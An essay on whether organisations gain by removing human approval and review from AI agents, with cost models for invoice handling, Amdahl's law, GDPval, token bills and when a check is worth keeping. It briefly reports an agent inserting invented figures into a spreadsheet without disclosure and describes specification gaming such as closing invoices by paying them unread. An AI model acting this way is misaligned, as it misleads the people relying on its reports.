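# Why organisations gain from running AI agents with less human intervention

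## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps without a person telling it each step. An organisation can give an agent a job, such as paying invoices, fixing software or answering customers, and decide how much human work to keep in it. Someone might approve every action, check a sample of the results, or step in only when something breaks. Writers on AI risk have expected for years that organisations will keep less and less of this human work, because it costs money and takes time, and because a system that nobody steers may find better ways to do the job.

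*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues in one paragraph that organisations that deploy more agentic systems than their competitors would likely make more profit, for two reasons. First, a more agentic system needs less human intervention, whether to make decisions or to spell out procedures, so it might do the task much more cheaply. Second, it will often do the task better. Nobody has told it how to reach the goal, so it can draw on a larger set of candidate solutions (the search space), some of which could be much more efficient than anything a human could have found. The paper's only evidence for the second reason is move 37, a confusing move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol.

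That paragraph contains no cost figures and is a small part of a paper about harm. Chan and colleagues list economic incentives as one of five factors that favour more agentic systems, alongside military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, weak regulation, and the chance that agency emerges unplanned as models improve. They also hedge nearly every step with "might", "often" or "could". Later versions of the argument tend to omit these hedges. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, attributes the move from tools to agents to "inexorable economic incentives".

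### What makes a system more agentic

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. Four characteristics raise it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without a concrete specification of how.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
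- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, goes through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest. The user specifies less and no longer intervenes between steps, and what the system reads first affects what it looks for afterwards. They add that the user would not need "(or be able to)" specify which papers were relevant, so the same change that saves the user labour also removes control.

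They consider a factory robot autonomous but not agentic. They take autonomy to mean running without a human operator for a long time, which many factory robots do. But such a robot works only inside the factory, and its actions affect only the intended outcome, the product. Engineers have usually fixed its movements in advance, so there is little underspecification. The robot is high on something like directness of impact and low on the rest.

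The robot replaces a great deal of human labour with hardly any agency, and so does a standing order that pays the rent on the first of each month. If a company replaces forty clerks with a fixed script, the saving comes from ordinary automation. To credit agency with a gain, one has to compare the agent with the best fixed procedure available as well as with the people who did the job before.

### The human work inside a task

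Human intervention here means any work people do within a task that an organisation has given to an AI system. There are several kinds, and paying supplier invoices involves all of them.

Someone in the accounts department *specifies* the system's job: match each invoice to a purchase order, pay on day 30, and hold anything without a delivery note. A manager *approves* payments before they are sent. At the end of the month, a clerk *checks* the payments against the bank statement, finds that one supplier has received the same amount twice, and *corrects* the error by asking for a refund. Then a supplier disputes how many boxes arrived. The system cannot settle this, so it escalates the case by handing it to a person, who *takes over*, phones the warehouse and finishes the job by hand.

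These kinds of intervention have different costs and cause different delays. The company pays for a specification once and reuses it, but it pays for approval on every invoice, and each invoice waits until the manager gets to it. A clerk can check a sample instead of every invoice. The cost of correction grows with the number of errors. Taking over is rare but slow, because the person has to work out what has happened so far. Reducing one kind of intervention can also increase another. If the manager stops approving payments, more duplicates may go out, and the clerk would then spend more time on refunds.

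Researchers usually sort these arrangements into levels. The practice goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the role left to the user. The invoice examples in the last column are illustrations.

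| User's role | Division of work | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | A clerk tells the system to match, then to schedule, then to pay |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together, and the user can edit the work or take control | The clerk handles foreign suppliers and edits the system's drafts for the rest |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The system asks which of two budgets to charge |
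| Approver | The agent asks only when it fails, or when a case is risky or needs a go-ahead | The clerk signs off payments above a set amount |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch | The clerk reads the payment log |

Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" at the approver level. A manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without reading still costs the company a salary and delays the payments, but provides little protection. The number of approvals a company has kept is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they provide.

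### Tools against agents

The economic argument developed in a dispute about safety. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected an obvious option, which he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, scores many routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The tool then summarises that calculation for a person, whereas the agent executes the action. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, so they can keep a system's intelligence without having it act.

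Karnofsky allowed that, for data collection, programmers could let the system skip specific steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. Applying this rule to one step after another would gradually remove human review from data collection.

A system can be both agentic and a tool, although the terms appear as opposites in the dispute. It can have wide freedom in working out its advice but no power to act on it. The literature-review system is more agentic than a search engine by all the criteria above, but it could still be a tool by Karnofsky's definition because its output is a document that somebody reads.

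Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose on two fronts, one of them economic. A person in the loop becomes the slowest step, so speeding up everything else gains less and less (Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing). Customers also want results rather than advice, just as people would rather be at their destination without having driven there than get good directions. Gwern concedes that regulation, odd situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, "but the pressure will always be there".

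The other, less familiar argument is about learning. Gwern holds that a system that can act will also learn better, because learning involves choosing which part of an input to process, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and which experiment to run next. In a very simple case, a learner has to find the cut-off point on a line between two classes. If it gets labelled examples at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to bring its error down to ε. If it can ask for the label of any point it likes, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is roughly ten labels instead of roughly a thousand. Gwern's harder case is a robot arm. A dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that learns only from the dataset has no example of success to learn from, while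 one that can try a movement and adjust will make progress.

Gwern's argument is a good one about how to train AI, but it is less relevant to how a company staffs its accounts department. Many of the "actions" Gwern describes happen inside the software. One is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. A system can use attention, pick its own training examples and tune its own settings while a person still reviews and decides on all of its output. Only the outermost kind of action, trying things in the real world and learning from the results, requires anyone to give up an approval.

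#### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it is a tool. So where actions do not help, it does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it can do better. In symbols, let T be the set of behaviours open to a tool, A the set open to an agent, and V(x) the value of behaviour x. Since T is a subset of A,

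max V(x) over A ≥ max V(x) over T,

because adding options to a set cannot lower its maximum.

That is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and no company can buy either. Companies get systems with whatever behaviour training and configuration produced, and a larger set of options leaves more room for errors in training. Gwern recognises this and explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and that its horizon is long enough to make the exploration worthwhile.

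A made-up example shows how much depends on the second assumption. Suppose an agent makes 40 wrong payments, at a cost of $500 each, before it learns which invoices to leave alone, and then saves $2 on every invoice. The wrong payments cost $20,000, so the agent breaks even after 10,000 invoices. A company with 100,000 invoices a year breaks even in about five weeks, but one with 1,000 a year needs ten years, by which time it will have changed its suppliers and probably its software. The smaller company is therefore better off with the tool, and the theorem is of no use to it.

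The proof also assumes that V measures what the company cares about. In practice, an agent maximises a stated measure, such as invoices closed per hour. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares setting such a measure to writing a contract between a principal and the agent who works for them, which is always incomplete. A wider range of actions gives an AI agent more ways to score well on the measure without doing the job (specification gaming). For example, an AI agent that can make payments, rather than only recommend them, could close invoices by paying them unread.

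A more basic problem is that the proof leaves out the person. A company chooses between an agent and a tool with somebody using it, and the agent's possible behaviours do not include everything that the tool and its user can do together. For example, the clerk using the tool may know that a supplier rang yesterday to say that its email account had been hacked. The agent cannot use that information unless it asks the clerk, which brings back human intervention. The company may also reasonably pay extra for a system that has no access to its bank account, rather than one that has access but does not empty it.

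None of this refutes Gwern's economic argument, which doesn't depend on the proof. But it does mean that nobody can settle in advance, for all tasks, whether the agent outperforms the tool and its user, because that depends on the data, the volume of work, the measure of performance and what the user knows.

#### Specialisation, and a change of mind

Karnofsky himself moved some way towards the other side. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2016, he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He did not give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk than before that they would prove infeasible.

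In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared language models to a forklift, which makes its driver stronger than a champion weightlifter but has no aims of its own. Replying to Gwern, he said the question was more about specialisation than competition. He argued that training for prediction on static data is hard to beat as a way of turning computing power into intelligence. Large models that take no actions would therefore do most of the computation, which he put at 99.9 per cent, and a light layer on top would turn them into a chatbot or a trading agent.

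That figure is out of date. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers scaled up next-word prediction from 2018 to 2023, by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and have since shifted to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Gwern and Barak were therefore each partly right, since developers start from a predictor and then train it to act. Barak's reply hardly addresses the incentive to remove people. He grants that agents are useful, does not insist that humans stay in the loop, and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. Drexler (2019) does disagree about the economics in *Reframing Superintelligence*. In Gwern's summary, he expects narrow tool AI to win out despite the benefits of agency.

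### Carlsmith on both sides of the incentive

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most even-handed treatment of whether anyone needs agents at all. He defines agents more narrowly than Chan and colleagues do, as systems that make and execute plans using a model of the world that includes how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He allows that a system that only answers questions could be an agent in this sense, so his arguments are more about planning than supervision.

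He gives several reasons not to expect such systems. Many tasks, such as translating text or classifying proteins, do not seem to need planning. Specialised systems may need less of it than general ones, as specialised workers do. AI systems in 2021 mostly lacked it, which might have indicated what the economy would want. Systems that plan also carry risks that could deter buyers, and they might raise moral concerns about the systems themselves. The argument from the AI of 2021 has weakened the most, since OpenAI released Codex, an autonomous agent that takes on complex tasks, in May 2025. The point about translation still holds, and it applies to a lot of office work.

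Carlsmith gives three reasons in favour: planning is useful, training a planner may be the most efficient way to get a system that can learn many tasks, and planning may emerge without being intended in any sufficiently sophisticated system. He puts most weight on usefulness. Selling a product or running an experiment requires choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that cannot do this will be of limited use. But he distrusts this intuition, because claims of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need it too" have a poor track record. He would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

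In Carlsmith's example of a company's chief executive, one system generates business plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth splits them into sub-tasks. The four systems plan together, though none of them does so alone. A person could do any of these jobs, including the oversight. Carlsmith thinks this may well prove a useful check, but he also expects pressure to remove the person as the other parts get faster. He adds in a footnote that if the human's part does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may make no difference whether a human or an AI does it. For a company, this supports cutting approvals that nobody reads, but not those that stop bad payments.

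### What is true by definition

Chan and colleagues write that a less agentic system "by definition would require more human intervention". This is right for two of their four characteristics. More underspecification means fewer instructions, and more directness of impact means fewer people between the system and the world. Goal-directedness and long-term planning don't necessarily reduce human intervention. For example, a system can plan forty steps ahead and still need a person to approve each one.

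Even where the definition applies, it covers only the human work needed to run the system. It leaves out the work of correcting errors and taking over cases that have gone wrong. An agent that pays invoices without approval can run without a manager, but it may need three clerks to correct its mistakes. A company has to count both kinds of work to know whether the total falls.

"Cheaper" is therefore an empirical claim, and it has to include the cost of computing and mistakes. "Better" is also an empirical claim. A larger search space contains more good solutions but also more bad ones, so the organisation gains only if the system reaches the good ones and somebody or something can identify them. Chan and colleagues discuss the objection that deployed AI systems often do not work, which could put buyers off more agentic ones. They answer that hype and heavy investment will probably overwhelm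 this barrier. That may be a fair prediction of what organisations will do, but it gives no reason to think they will profit from it.

Three questions remain for any given task. Does removing the human work save money once the organisation has paid for everything that replaces it? Does the system find better solutions than the ones already in use? Would people with the same time and budget, using ordinary software, have found those better solutions anyway?

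## Counting what removing human steps saves

A company can have a person do a task, have an agent do it with some human steps left in, or have the agent do it alone. Under any of these arrangements, one task costs

C = wh + dt + m + F/N

Here h is the hours people spend on the task and w is their hourly pay. The time from request to result is t hours, and each hour of delay costs the company d. The bill for using the model is m. F is what the company spends per year on connecting the agent to its systems and maintaining it, and N is the number of tasks per year.

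Suppose the company with 100,000 invoices a year pays a clerk $30 an hour, and each invoice takes ten minutes. If an agent prepares the payments instead, a manager on $60 an hour needs one minute to approve each of them. The model costs 20 cents an invoice, and integration and maintenance come to $50,000 a year. Delay costs nothing, because the invoices aren't due for weeks. (All these prices are made up.)

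| Cost per invoice | Clerk | Agent, manager approves | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Model usage | $0 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Integration and maintenance | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total at 100,000 invoices a year | $5.00 | $1.70 | $0.70 |
| Total at 1,000 invoices a year | $5.00 | $51.20 | $50.20 |

The larger company saves $330,000 a year by bringing in the agent, and another $100,000 by dropping the approval. A company with 1,000 invoices should keep its clerk. But the approval costs $1 an invoice at either company, because the integration bill is the same with or without the approval. So a company that already runs an agent can ignore the fixed costs when deciding whether to keep the approval. It has to compare the manager's pay and the cost of the delay with the price of any software checks it would add and the losses from errors the manager would have caught.

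Even the $1 is a saving only if the manager spends the time on other work or the organisation stops paying for it. Approving 100,000 invoices takes 1,667 hours, about a year of full-time work. Approving 1,000 takes 17 hours over a year, and removing that work won't change the manager's salary.

Waiting time has little to do with wages. The manager spends a minute on a payment, but the payment may wait until morning. Suppose requests arrive evenly through the week, and the manager answers instantly from nine to five, Monday to Friday. The average request still waits about 15 hours, because the office is closed for 128 of the week's 168 hours. That delay costs nothing on an invoice due on day 30, but it could cost an online shop whose checkout has failed far more than the manager's pay. The shop would probably pay somebody to be on call, though, so removing the approval would save it only the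 on-call pay and a few minutes of lost sales.

Volume matters for speed as well as for fixed costs. If the number of invoices suddenly doubles, the company can start a second copy of the agent at once, but hiring a second manager takes weeks. An agent that works alone is therefore worth most to a company whose workload changes suddenly or whose customers want work done at night.

### Amdahl's law

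Suppose a task contains h hours of human work that the company keeps and a hours of other work. An agent takes over the other work and does it s times faster. The task used to take h + a hours and now takes h + a/s, so the speed-up is

(h + a) / (h + a/s)

As s grows, a/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a limit of (h + a)/h, a result known as Amdahl's law. If the human work took a tenth of the original time, no agent can make the whole task more than ten times faster while that work stays.

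A ten-hour task might include one hour of human approval. If an agent cuts the other nine hours to 0.1 hours, the whole task takes 1.1 hours. That is about nine times faster, and the approval now takes up 91% of the time. If the company also drops the approval, the task takes 0.1 hours, which is 11 times faster again.

The gain from dropping the approval depends on how good the agent already is:

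| Time for the other work | Total with approval | Human share | Speed-up from dropping the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 10 hours | 10% | 1.11 times |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.1 hours | 1.1 hours | 91% | 11 times |
| 0.01 hours | 1.01 hours | 99% | 101 times |

The first row corrects a small error in Gwern's essay, which says that removing a step that takes 10% of the time can raise output by at most 10%. Removing the step cuts the time by 10%, but it raises output per hour by about 11%, because 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. The difference becomes large for bigger steps. Gwern is right about the other example, a trading system in which a human accounts for half the delay. While the human remains, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now.

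In every row of the table, replacing the person saves the company one hour of somebody's time and one hour's pay. A company that does this task ten times a year saves ten hours a year, however good the agent is. Gwern concludes that the gain from replacing the person "increases greatly" as the AI improves, and that it may justify using an AI that is worse in many other respects, but the gain increases only as a ratio.

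The ratio matters when speed earns money, as it does in trading, or when the company wants much more of the work done. In the third row, one agent can finish ten tasks in the time it takes a person to approve one. To use all of that capacity and keep the approvals, the company would need ten approvers, and their wages would be nearly the whole cost. A company with a fixed number of invoices doesn't need the extra capacity or the extra approvers.

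### How much of the headline survives review

The most widely quoted estimate of what AI saves on office work comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks that OpenAI released in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its 1,320 tasks from their own work, covering 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared AI and human products without being told which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. They rated GPT-5's work better than the human expert's in 39.0%.

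OpenAI's announcement *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) said that models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It added that the figures cover only the model's running time and the price of using it. They leave out the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a workplace would need. They also count every product the model finished, good or bad.

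The paper's appendix puts some of this back. It imagines an expert who gives the task to the model, reviews the result, and tries again if it isn't good enough. After n failures, the expert does the job from scratch. Let M be the model's time, R the review time, E the expert's own time for the task, and p the chance that the model's product is good enough. Every attempt costs M + R, and attempt number k happens only if the previous k − 1 all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1). Adding up the attempts, and then the expert's own work if they all fail, gives an expected time of

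T = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p + (1 − p)^n × E

The experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, and a review took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts, at about four and a half minutes per task, so an attempt and its review took about 113.5 minutes. If GPT-5 makes one attempt, with a probability of success of p = 0.39, and the expert does the task when it fails, the expected time is 113.5 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This is 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone. If the expert keeps trying until the model succeeds, the expected time is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster. An expert's work costs $361 per task and a review $86. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the expert before counting reviews and failed attempts, and between 1.18 and 1.63 times cheaper after counting them. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, making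 one attempt and having the expert step in when it failed took longer than doing the task without AI.

Using the model saves time only if p is greater than (M + R)/E, which for GPT-5 is 28%. Above that threshold, the time spent on human review limits the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Even a model that never failed would make the task only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing the result. Without the review, the task would be 90 times faster, so most of that speedup comes from not checking the work.

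These estimates err in both directions. Patwardhan and colleagues note that an expert would improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing, so the true savings could be larger. They also count any work that doesn't beat an experienced professional's as a failure. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and a company that accepts such work has a higher p. On the other hand, the figure for repeated attempts uses one average p for all tasks. In practice a model will succeed quickly on some tasks and never on others, and an expert who keeps retrying a task the model can't do loses nearly two hours per attempt.

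The formula also leaves out the time it takes to specify the job. GDPval's prompts give the model the full context, which somebody has to write. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

Newer models have a much better chance of success. LLM Stats' *GDPval-MM*, a tracker's page for a variant of the test, lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, though that score may count ties as successes, unlike GPT-5's 39.0%. If it represents the chance of a good enough result, and running time and review time haven't changed, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.3 with one attempt and 3.0 with repeated attempts, up from 1.12 and 1.39. Because the ceiling is 3.6, models released since then can add little more unless their work is also quicker to check. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which Claude Opus 5.5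 led in November 2026, ranks models against each other on the same tasks, so it doesn't show how often they beat people.

### Workers and agents on the same tasks

GDPval's savings come from a formula, whereas *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded people and agents as they worked. The researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The freelancers could use any software, including AI.

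On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers finished successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is 96.2% and 90.4% less. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to spot. One agent that couldn't read scanned bills put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without saying they were invented.

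Even with the more expensive model, an agent's attempt costs $22.40 less than a person's work, enough to pay for about 45 minutes of checking at $30 an hour. That might be enough time to check a short spreadsheet, but perhaps not a long report with figures from many files.

About a quarter of the freelancers chose to use AI. Those who used it for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. Having it do the whole task made people 17.7% slower than those without AI, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only a quarter of the AI users, or about three people. Wang and colleagues also note that workers with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task, so these workers might have been slow anyway. Still, GPT-4o's result in GDPval has the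 same explanation, since checking and redoing poor work can take longer than doing the job.

Some human steps also save time. Manus failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person gathered the files first, Manus completed the analysis 68.7% faster than the human worker alone. A company that had cut this step to save wages would not have got the analysis.

The agents in this study ran on models that are now more than a year old. Agents have since become faster and more reliable at operating a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes, so the newer model needed 47% less time. But if an expert then spent GDPval's 109 minutes on review, the total time would fall by only 19%, from 184 minutes to 149.

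### Why the bill can grow faster than the task

An eight-hour job costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour job. An agent's bill can grow faster than that. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, and an agent works in rounds. In each round the model reads the history of the job so far and chooses an action, such as opening a file. The result joins the history, and all of it goes back to the model for the next round. If each round adds k tokens, then over n rounds the model reads

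k + 2k + … + nk = kn(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens a round, 20 rounds come to 420,000 tokens and 40 rounds to 1.64 million. The job is twice as long and the reading nearly four times as much.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight models on 500 real software problems. Agents used about 1,000 times more tokens than a chat about code or a single reasoning question, and most of those tokens were input. A history that grows by a steady amount per round gives the quadratic growth in input described above, although the paper calls the growth exponential. Providers steeply discount text that the model has already processed, but rereading such text was still the largest cost in every phase of the work in a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Software that shortens the history during the work can slow the growth in input, but it may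 drop something the agent needs later.

The bill is also hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that runs on the same problem could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. Accuracy tended to peak at an intermediate cost, and in the most expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models' advance estimates of their own token use were too low and correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best). A person watching a run might notice an agent repeating work, but a spending cap limits the waste for much less money.

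Failed runs also add to the cost. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of going wrong per hour of work. *Agent Economics* (2026) calculates that if the agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes about 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour ones. If an attempt costs $1 per hour of task length, each success costs $2, $8 and $64 respectively, so a task four times as long costs 32 times as much to complete. This assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a failure for free. If the agent became less likely to fail once it was well into a job, the cost would rise less steeply with task length.

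In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure the effect using a chart from METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete. The chart shows how the length of task a model can complete half the time grows as more money is spent on running the model. A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, or about 25 times as much money for a task less than three times as long.

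I would not rely much on the $240 figure. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older model, and Ord warns that the true costs could be several times lower. The method also exaggerates the cost of a typical task. To reach a two-hour average, a model has to solve some tasks that are much longer than two hours, and the spending limit has to be high enough for those.

### Long runs against wages in 2026

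More recent runs have been much cheaper than people. In MirrorCode, a test from METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved one of the tasks in 14 hours for $251, and that METR and Epoch AI think a person would need 2 to 17 weeks. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, the person would cost $9,600 to $81,600, so the agent cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much.

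*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that a single run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600, and that the AI worked for 19 days without human intervention. The same money would buy about 22 hours of the engineer's time, but the program might take a person months. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model in the test, solved 56% of the tasks. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each solved task costs 1.8 times as much as a single run, which is still far less than paying the engineer.

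The human figure in such comparisons is usually an estimate, and it can be too high. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or outside contractor would need than to the time needed by a professional who knows the job. Its tasks are also "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and can't be scored automatically. A program rebuilt from an existing one is unusually easy to check because the original shows exactly what it should do.

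Agents do much worse against people on open-ended improvement. METR has also calculated an "expenditure horizon", the level of spending at which people become better value than an agent. On NanoGPT, a project to improve the training of a small language model, The Decoder reports horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort in total. METR hadn't tested newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, which may have higher horizons.

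Some companies still have very large AI bills. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that computing costs his team far more than its employees do (*AI can cost more than human workers now*, 2026). His team works on deep learning, so much of that computing may not be replacing anyone's labour. *What Happens When AI Costs More Than Workers?* (Ashford, 2026) reports that Swan AI, a four-person company, had an AI bill of $113,000 for one month. Neither figure is a cost per task, so the size of Swan AI's bill doesn't show whether its four people are getting the work of forty or wasting most of the money.

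*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with the code changes they submitted over five weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens, they submitted only about 10% more changes. This doesn't prove that the extra tokens were wasted, because engineers chose how much to use the agents and often used them for research and planning that never shows up as code. The engineers' time still cost more than the tokens.

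A company like JetBrains can save more on people's hours than on the model. The opposite may be true at Swan AI, where cutting the AI bill by a tenth would save more than the cost of a full-time approver, which is about $9,600 a month at $60 an hour.

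## Deciding when a human check is worth its cost

In the invoice example, each approval costs $1 of a manager's time. The manager will stop some bad payments, and the company should keep the approval only if stopping them is worth an average of more than $1 per invoice.

Let e be the chance that the agent has made an error, d the chance that a reviewer catches it, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of the check, including the delay. Without the check, errors cost the company eL per case on average. With it, the company pays c and still loses e(1 − d)L through the errors that the reviewer misses. The check is therefore worth keeping if

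e × d × L > c

Suppose an agent gets 2% of cases wrong, an error costs $500, and a $4 check catches 60% of errors. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 per case, more than its $4 cost, so the company should keep it. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, the check saves only $3 per case and the company should drop it. The saving also falls to $3 if the error rate stays at 2% but a tired reviewer catches only 30% of errors.

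| | Error rate | Share caught | Check saves | Errors and check together | Errors with no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive reviewer | 2% | 60% | $6 | $8 | $10 |
| Better agent | 1% | 60% | $3 | $6 | $5 |
| Tired reviewer | 2% | 30% | $3 | $11 | $10 |

Dropping the check saves money in both of the lower rows. With the better agent, the company then pays $5 a case, down from $8. With the tired reviewer, it pays $10 because the agent still makes as many errors, and it would do better to spend up to $2 a case on making the reviewer attentive again. The company can't tell which situation it is in from the number of errors caught, since the reviewer catches six per 1,000 cases in both.

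The check costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below c/(dL), which is 1.33% here. That can change if the company responds to the agent's improvement by giving it bigger jobs. If an error then costs $1,000, the check is worth its cost again at a 1% error rate. L covers only the company's own losses, and the law may require a check even when it costs the company more than it saves.

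Reviewers also overrule correct work. If they do this to a share f of correct cases, at a cost of K each time, the check is worth keeping only if edL − (1 − e)fK > c. Wrongly holding an invoice costs little more than a phone call, but K is as large as L when a reviewer replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the example, a reviewer who did this to more than about 1.2% of correct cases would do more harm than good, even if the check were free.

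The agent's error rate, e, is often the hardest number to find. If a company examines n cases thoroughly and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. So 225 clean cases are enough to show that the agent is below the 1.33% threshold. For an error that costs $1 million, the threshold is one in 150,000, and the company would need 450,000 clean cases. Few companies will have that many, so for rare disasters the rule's result depends mostly on a guess. A company that drops a check also stops learning what e is. Checking one case in 20 averages only 20 cents a case and would show if the agent got worse.

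### Checking only the doubtful cases

A company can check only the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose some warning sign, such as a new supplier, marks out 10% of cases that contain 70% of the errors. The error rate among these is 14%, so a $4 check prevents an average loss of $42. Among the rest it is about 0.67%, so the same check prevents an average loss of only $2. After paying for the checks, checking only the marked cases saves an average of $3.80 across all cases, while checking everything saves $2.

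An agent's own confidence can serve as the warning sign. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether somebody in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Verdicts below a chosen level of confidence would go to a clinician. If a share v goes to review, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

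R = (1 − v)a + vh

where a is the agent's accuracy on the verdicts that nobody reviews and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

On their own, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. At that target, a hospital group with 100,000 audits a year would need 9,600 fewer reviews with Sonnet 5 than with GPT-5.4.

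The formula helps show how useful the confidence scores were. The researchers chose each threshold to reach 81% on half of the cases, which left a safety margin, and then tested it on the other half. A hospital that picked cases for review at random would have to review about 48% of them to reach 81% with either system. Compared with random selection, using GPT-5.4's confidence scores reduced the number of reviews by about a fifth, and using Sonnet 5's reduced it by about two fifths.

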